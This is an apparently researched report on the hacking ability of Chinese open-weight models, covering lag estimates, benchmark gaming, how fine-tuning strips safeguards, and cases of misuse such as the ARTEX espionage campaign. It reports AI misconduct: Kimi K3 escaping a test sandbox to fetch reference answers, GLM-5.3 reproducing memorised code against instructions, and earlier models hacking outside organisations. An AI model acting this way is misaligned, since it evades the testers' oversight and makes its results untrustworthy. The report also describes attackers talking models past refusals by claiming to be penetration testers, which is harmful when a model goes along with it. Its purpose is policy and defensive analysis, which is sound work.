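| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
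| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

In AISI's tests, both models trail further on the long attack than on short tasks. One likely reason is that small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a model succeeded at each of 32 steps 97% of the time and could not retry, it would finish the chain in about 38% of runs. At 90% per step, it would finish in about 3%. Real models can retry, so these figures only illustrate how two models with similar results on single tasks can differ widely on a complete break-in.

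The choice of benchmarks explains much of the rest. Several observers think that Chinese models do better on well-known public tests than in actual use. Clark wrote that K3 had some brittleness that looked to him like "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to score well on benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Clark works at Anthropic, which competes with K3's developer, Moonshot, but thezvi also expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

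The best evidence for the charge is CAISI's comparison of its own results with DeepSeek's. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was 16 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench and 17 points behind on a version of ARC-AGI-2. Neither test is public, so developers can't easily train on them. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6. An index that relied mostly on familiar public tests would therefore show V4 Pro closer to the frontier than CAISI's did.

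Memorised answers can also inflate scores. The security firm Irregular tested Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on finding software bugs and told it not to reproduce code from memory. The model did so anyway in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An evaluator who counted only correct answers would have overrated its ability to find new bugs. This makes lag estimates based on published vulnerabilities less reliable, but it doesn't show that the true lag is longer, because closed models may also have memorised public code.

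The newest Kimi model compares better with closed models on benchmarks than in real use. Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks in one index, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, two more than GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had ever scored so highly against the frontier. Agent Arena ranks models on real users' sessions, based on whether users confirm that a task succeeded, whether they complain or correct the model, and whether its commands fail. It put K3.1 Pro first among open models but only thirteenth overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3.1 Pro's score is based on more than 17,500 sessions.

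Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is one disputed explanation for how Chinese developers stay so close to American ones. The Decoder suggests that it could also explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at general tasks, since Anthropic's filters block answers to advanced attack requests, so few such answers would end up in the copied data. That wouldn't explain GLM-5.2, which CAISI found closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

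A lag measured on release day can also understate what the same weights could do after more training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Z.ai reports that this more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploit benchmarks in about two months. An outside group would need Z.ai's skill and a great deal of computing power to do the same, but it could start from the GLM-5.2 weights that people downloaded in June.

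### Did a downloadable model match Claude Mythos Preview?

AISI wrote that its finding of a 4 to 7 month lag was "not predictive of whether future open weight models will replicate" the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Anyone planning around the lag will still be tempted to use it as a forecast, and by December 2026 enough time had passed to check how accurate that forecast would have been.

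Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model improved on earlier frontier models, and significantly so on multi-step attacks. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. If Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind, counting from the announcement, they would match it between 7 August and 7 November.

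GLM-5.3 arrived inside that window. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The weights therefore came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. Axios also reported that GLM-5.3 was ahead of American models on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities, but behind them on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can exploit them.

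Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%) (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models with this ability "have now arrived".

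Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight rivals, but government evaluators also found a large advance. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before mid-August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.

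The evidence is weaker on long attacks, where Mythos Preview had stood out most in AISI's testing. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although The Straits Times cautions that the tests were not identical. Pogorelec reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3's result as part of a progression that closed models had begun with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months earlier. On The Last Ones, the best published result for a Chinese open-weight model is K3's average of 17 steps and one complete run in ten, compared with Mythos Preview's 22 steps and three complete runs. With only ten runs each, the difference in complete runs means little, but the gap in average steps is harder to dismiss.

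Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face on 5 November, two days short of seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. In Moonshot's own tests, which IT之家 reprinted, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4 for GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, a newer benchmark of the same kind, it scored 20.7, compared with 15.0 for GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, these scores would put K3.1 Pro ahead of Mythos Preview.

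However, independent evaluators do not appear to have tested K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by early December. Ding and Anderson reported that Moonshot reduced that ability before release. If the model's scores come from before the reduction, the downloadable version would do worse.

Other Chinese developers offered less to compare. Moonshot included DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 in the same table but gave no ExploitBench score for it. The DeepSeek model beat K3.1 Pro by 85.7 to 81.0 on one of Moonshot's internal hacking tests. MiniMax had not yet published M4's weights, and Alibaba had published the weights of only one small Qwen4 model.

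So a downloadable model had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within AISI's range, but none had been shown to match it at running a long attack. This is only one case, and the next jump may take more or less time to spread. Closed models had also improved in the meantime. In Moonshot's table, Opus 5.5 scored 91.0 on ExploitBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 100. In July, thezvi said that Chinese models were fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now", meaning that closed models gained more in each month. The gap in ability between the best closed model and the best downloadable one can therefore grow even if the lag stays at four or five months.

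## What happens to safeguards once weights are public?

Hacking benchmarks measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Whether a criminal can get the same help from a downloaded copy depends on which protections come with it and how long they last. Publishing the weights has different effects on the three kinds of protection developers use: service-level safeguards such as filters and account bans, refusal training, and capability removal, which keeps dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model.

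### Filters stay behind on the server

A developer can publish its filters together with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever runs the model can switch them off with no effort. The filters still help a school or hospital that wants them, but they do nothing to stop a user who doesn't want them.

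Safeguards on models that stay on the developer's servers have been improving. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around every system they tested. AISI saw less progress on open-weight models, which it called "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", as Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives up more protection than it would have a few years ago.

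### Refusals travel with the weights

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. In refusal training, the developer gives it harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. A downloaded copy still tends to refuse such requests, at least at first.

Recent Chinese models refused very little hacking work even before anyone altered them. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro occasionally declined one of the short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what compiled software does). Kimi K3 complied in the UK AISI / CAISI tests before Moonshot published its weights, so it apparently complied in the form Moonshot was already offering. Ding and Anderson report that K3 also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, which researchers said showed that it lacked cybersecurity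 controls.

These findings don't show that K3 refuses less than its American competitors would without their filters, because the evaluators ran the American models with service-level safeguards switched off. A low refusal rate may also be deliberate, since security professionals ask for the same kind of help every day and a model that declined all such requests would be of little use to them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites research by Jain and others that helps explain why further training can remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and they return quickly when further training requires them. A model that has learned to refuse a question about explosives usually still has the answer in its weights.

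A criminal doesn't have to remove a model's safeguards, because other people have already done it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Research they survey shows that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. A company that adapts Chinese weights for customer service or legal work could therefore end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, and would not find out unless it tested for this.

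### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model behave well even after somebody else has trained it further, which ordinary refusal training does not try to do. In one method, called TAR, the developer simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model during training, then adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer also trains the model on ordinary tasks at the same time so that it keeps its useful skills.

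Circuit breaking works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes text. Training keeps the activations for a set of harmless texts close to what they were, and pushes those for a set of harmful texts towards a direction at right angles to the original, which scrambles the information they carried. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations in ways that would normally produce unwanted output and trains the model to behave properly anyway.

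Later tests found that these protections can be removed quickly. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid the existing techniques (in each step, the model processes a batch of text and its weights are adjusted once). They did not use TAR in their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate. Two earlier studies had also found that TAR did not reliably withstand fine-tuning, and that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

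Developers of such defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues observed that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic recent comparison, tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences including TAR, and none kept its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, describes protections built into open-weight models as "early-stage and technically demanding".

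Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them burdensome. The extra work could still stop a criminal with little money or skill, but it would do much less against an intelligence service.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data addresses the problem earlier. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, when they learn to predict text, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. If the text never contained that material, later training cannot simply uncover it.

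O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this with biology. Their filter has two stages. The first searches every training document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.

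The rest go to a small classifier that the team trained on about 198,000 examples of threat-related biology, general biology and ordinary text. It estimates the probability that a document is dangerous, and the filter drops any document that scores above a fixed threshold. Because so few documents reach the classifier, it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens of a mixture richer in scientific and instructional material. One model trained on the unfiltered data. For another, the team dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the general text and 9% of the mixture. For a third, the team used the classifier to check the flagged documents in the mixture and dropped only about 5% of it.

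The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A program that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

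The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, as intended, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did. The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology.

Filtering did best when the team trained the models further. Over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text, the filtered models resisted the training more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking or similar methods. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

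These results come from the people who designed the defence, and other defences have looked much weaker once outsiders attacked them. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, data and code, so others can repeat the tests. Their longest attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is demanding by the standards of earlier research, but a well-funded group could use far more computing power.

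The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology by training it on threat-related documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to include errors. This worked no better than leaving the documents out. It often raised the model's score on the threat questions, perhaps because the rewritten texts taught it to recognise plausible answers.

### The limits of filtering

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of them held up when the testers both supplied the information and trained the model further.

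O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when one document contains the answer, but less so when an agent finds and combines dozens of sources without help, which few people could do as fast.

Filtering also removes harmless text. In the second training set, the classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the keyword search had flagged. Filtering by keywords alone would have discarded them. Checking more carefully takes more computing. It is also unclear whether the same filter would be strict enough at the scale of a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

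Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a version of data filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a widely used model. They find it hard to say why, because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how. From the research so far, they conclude that removing data on an entire scientific or engineering field can produce lasting protection, but that filtering out a narrow scientific topic or examples of bad behaviour, such as toxic language, does not.

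A developer could filter the whole field of computer security out of a model's training data, but this would be a serious problem because defenders need that knowledge as much as attackers do. Repairing a program and breaking into it both start with finding a flaw. A coding assistant can do without virology, but it can't do its job well without knowing how programs fail. Casper and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence.

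### Chinese models with less hacking ability

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers began trying to remove hacking-related material from the training of models meant for publication. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it had found security material and tasks about finding software vulnerabilities in the model's mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a phase of further text prediction on selected data after the main pre-training. Moonshot removed the material from both phases and kept the general programming tasks.

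Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these restrictions. It used an internal test, xdev-bench-hard, which requires a model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The figures for the two K3.1 versions come from The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and those for the other models come from IT之家's reprint of Moonshot's results table.

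| Model | Score on xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unrestricted version | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |

The restrictions doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves four out of five tasks. It does far better than GLM-5.3, which had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's test. Moonshot acknowledges that K3.1 Pro also outperforms its predecessor.

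Moonshot's comparison table gives K3.1 Pro 81.0 on this test, which is the restricted version's score. The table's 74.7 for ExploitBench is therefore probably from the restricted version too. If so, the model that anyone can download scores higher than GLM-5.3 on that benchmark even after the reduction.

K3.1 Pro retains so much ability partly because Moonshot made it by training K3 further, according to IT之家. K3 could already attack small, weakly defended networks, and K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot held back some of the improvement that further training would have brought. Moonshot's approach is much cheaper than pre-training a new model of 2.8 trillion parameters, but the research on filtering gives little reason to expect the same resistance to later fine-tuning.

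Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this allows it to publish a model that equals the best closed one. The permitted level also rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic improves its models, so the aim sets no fixed limit on what an attacker can download.

Tencent released its Hy4 model as a service on 4 November and promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety testing. The company said it had filtered out training material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. It kept defensive material, such as how to identify software flaws and help fix them. In a longer Reuters version of the story, Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's own security specialists found no sign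 that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

Hy4 shows how hard it is to separate attack from defence. Penetration testers break into their clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, and analysts reverse-engineer malicious software to understand it. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, its staff needed a model to analyse the attackers' code, and a model trained like Hy4 might have been worse at that. The material on identifying flaws that Tencent kept would also be useful to an attacker.

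Alibaba's latest flagship Qwen model also has reduced offensive ability, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba has kept the weights private, so service-level safeguards can still provide additional protection.

Reuters, Bloomberg and the other outlets that covered these changes all relied on what the companies said. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's results, and no outside test of Hy4 appears to have been published by early December. The companies have reason to present their models as restrained, since the commerce ministry had proposed its export limits the week before Moonshot's announcement. Outsiders can now measure K3.1 Pro's hacking ability from its published weights, but they cannot check how much of that ability Moonshot removed because it has not published the unrestricted version.

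No one has publicly shown how long the reductions would last under further training. According to Infobae, the South China Morning Post doubted that they would last, because anyone with enough equipment can modify a downloaded model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no current method eliminates the risk.

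Z.ai's step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how much a skilled group can add through post-training alone. A group trying to restore what Moonshot left out would also need suitable training material.

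## Who can run the largest models, and what misuse has been found?

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people own a machine that could run it, let alone train it further. Because of the cost of hardware, fewer people run private copies of the largest Chinese models than the download counts suggest. That cost does much less to limit who can use the models, because anyone can rent access.

### How much memory a model needs

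A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights, or parameters, fit into fast memory. People who run models themselves often round each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A data-centre graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least ten of them. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

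| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits per parameter | 141-gigabyte GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | none (a laptop is enough) |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 |

These GPU counts are minimums. K3's published files take up 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, and would need twelve GPUs. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, especially when an agent works through a long task. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but it selects different ones each time, so the operator needs to keep all of them available. Keeping some in ordinary memory or on a disk makes the model much slower.

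GPUs of this class typically sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. A company or an intelligence service can afford a dozen, but most individual criminals can't. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks Chinese hacking groups, had recorded no incident involving K3 by August 2026 and believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

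### What it costs to rent a model

AISI used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of its hacking test on a simulated company network. A run to the limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether or not the model completed the attack. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

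| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

AISI rented the open models from other companies, so its actual bills may have differed. V4 Pro was a weaker attacker than Opus on the simulated network, but about 70 V4 Pro attempts cost the same as one Opus run.

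Low prices are more typical of DeepSeek than of Chinese models in general. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security tested models on web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw it found, while GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, cost $10.49 and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan, and A Security priced GLM-5.3 on a different basis from the others.

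### What renting reveals

Customers of DeepSeek's own service send every request to DeepSeek in China. If people use a DeepSeek model through another hosting company, that company receives their requests and can log them. If someone rents bare GPUs and runs a downloaded copy, the cloud company has an account, a payment record and signs of heavy use, but cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run. If someone runs the model on their own hardware, nobody else sees the requests.

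Amazon showed how much a host can learn from the requests it receives. It runs decoy servers, some of which imitate popular services for reaching language models. In the autumn of 2026, attackers' AI agents sent these decoys requests that contained the agents' working memory, including records of their attacks. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents were stealing API keys, the codes that give customers access to paid models, and pooling the working ones to pay for more requests. Amazon says it disrupted the campaign on 5 November, about a month after it began.

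Account records can also point to the wrong person. Google's researchers found criminals running models on hacked corporate cloud accounts, with bills of up to $1 million before the victims cut them off (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, 2026). One underground service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models. It announced several outages, probably caused by victims finding the thefts and cancelling their keys. A criminal with a private copy of a model's weights wouldn't lose access when a key was cancelled.

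### Attacks on 14 countries with a DeepSeek model

The most detailed account of misuse is *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group linked to China. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers.

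The group used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. A human chose the targets and goals. One agent divided the work among others, which planned and carried out the steps and recorded what they learned in a shared store. The model decided which commands to run next and tried another route when one failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

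In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave an agent a 2022 export from the organisation's mail server. The export contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agent used them to forge an administrator's credential and read people's email. In one user's sent mail it found settings for the remote-access system, which it combined with a key from a 2024 leak to enter the internal network. The model did the laborious middle part, but the attack depended on stolen data that the operator already had.

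The main gain was speed. In The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers said that a person typing commands manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, 14 times the limit in AISI's runs. At AISI's rates, that would cost about $17 with V4 Pro and $1,190 with Opus, or about $3,300 and $238,000 for 200 such intrusions. These figures are rough, since the group may have used a different DeepSeek model and most targets probably took fewer tokens, but they show that a price that hardly matters for one attack can matter over a campaign.

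CrowdStrike identified the model from the attackers' own records. The server that directed the agents intermittently exposed its files to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The transcripts are good evidence of what the model did, but the attribution to Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's judgement, and Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a government or victim in the reports. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority confirmed that a known Chinese group had breached the country's foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*. The newspaper links that breach to CrowdStrike's Greek case, but CrowdStrike did not name the organisation involved.

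The number of victims is also uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, a figure that includes cases where it had only moderate confidence.

Attackers who use the ARTEX hacking framework seem to prefer Chinese models. The FBI examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found that most used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the Flash models' combination of capability and low cost, and to their lack of visible guardrails when users described an attack as penetration testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Other models could probably have carried out the attacks too. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked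 group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Help Net Security describes the techniques as familiar.

It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy of DeepSeek or paid for a hosted service. CrowdStrike's summary mentions DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which could describe either. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, a ban on publishing weights would not have stopped it, and the company could have seen its requests. The case is strong evidence that a cheap model with weak refusals helps attackers, but weaker evidence that they needed its weights.

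### Other cases of misuse

Attackers also use closed models, often together with Chinese ones. CrowdStrike traced attacks by four other groups between May and August 2026, against targets including Argentine health care organisations, and found that they used mostly Claude, along with DeepSeek. The groups often got past the safeguards by claiming to be running authorised security tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The security vendor Deepwatch describes a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used V4 Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to execute commands.

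Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who connected a DeepSeek model to an agent program. The agent searched for known flaws and tried to exploit three of them on its own, but failed each time because of how the targets were set up. The only confirmed data theft came from an attack the hacker carried out manually. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that none of the intended targets was fully compromised.

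TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating tasks to AI. It has scripts and logs that show hackers using DeepSeek, but it couldn't always identify the model. The rise could also have other causes, such as more staff or new orders.

The use of ARTEX doesn't prove that a Chinese model was involved. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that an attacker who exposed the personal data of about 67,000 customers of South Korean banks combined ARTEX with Claude Code. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* relays a December 2026 New York Times report that hackers linked to China had used ARTEX to breach systems at the FBI and CIA, but that does not establish which model they used.

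Press accounts can also exaggerate the damage. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes the same figure as attempted sign-ins, and iAfrica reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers.

ARTEX's author withdrew it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October because of the abuse. Copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet. A developer that tried to withdraw published model weights would face the same problem.

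There is less evidence on fraud. Amazon found ARTEX agents in a campaign that tried to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks using live deepfakes. It is unclear which language model the campaign used, and the deepfakes would have required separate software.

Warnings about biological weapons concern what models may soon be able to do. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, includes biological weapons among the dangers of Chinese AI. Ding and Anderson report that in November Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' hacking ability "and soon the bio ability" would become strong enough to do real harm. Biological misuse would also be harder to detect than hacking, because an intrusion leaves records on the victim's network, while asking a private copy of a model about growing a pathogen leaves none that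 outsiders can see.

### The Kimi K3 sandbox episode

In August 2026 researchers announced that Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Frontier Security, an American research firm, had been testing the model's defensive skills and meant to cut it off from the internet, but the sandbox blocked only incoming connections. While inspecting its environment, K3 found that it could send outgoing requests. It then fetched the test's reference solutions from GitHub and used them as its answers. Business Standard reports that K3 used no previously unknown software flaw and hacked no outside website or service.

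Reports differ on whose sandbox it was. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says it was AISI's, as do Ding and Anderson. Business Standard says Frontier Security was running the test in a sandbox built on AISI's benchmark software. This version is more plausible because it explains why both organizations are named. AISI had not responded to Bloomberg when the story appeared.

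Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, called K3's behaviour "specification gaming", meaning it met the test's goal in a way the testers didn't intend. He also told Bloomberg that the absence of guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model". The episode does little to support that, because looking up answers through an open connection takes no hacking skill, but it does show that K3 may cheat when it has the chance. Anyone who runs a private copy as an agent has to contain it themselves.

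American models had behaved worse in earlier tests, where they escaped and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. According to Business Standard, those models were either unreleased or had their safeguards weakened for testing, whereas K3 was already available for download.

### Defensive use

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate the July 2026 attack on its systems. Closed models had declined to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal, although the attackers had used closed models themselves. GLM-5.2 needs only three data-centre GPUs at 4 bits per parameter. Hugging Face ran it in-house, so it did not have to send evidence from its network to another company.

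Developers can also give defenders a head start. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

Cheap models let small organisations afford to test their own systems, but some of the models' faults matter more to defenders than to attackers. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned target on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. A tester who enters a system without permission may break the law, a risk that is unlikely to deter a criminal.

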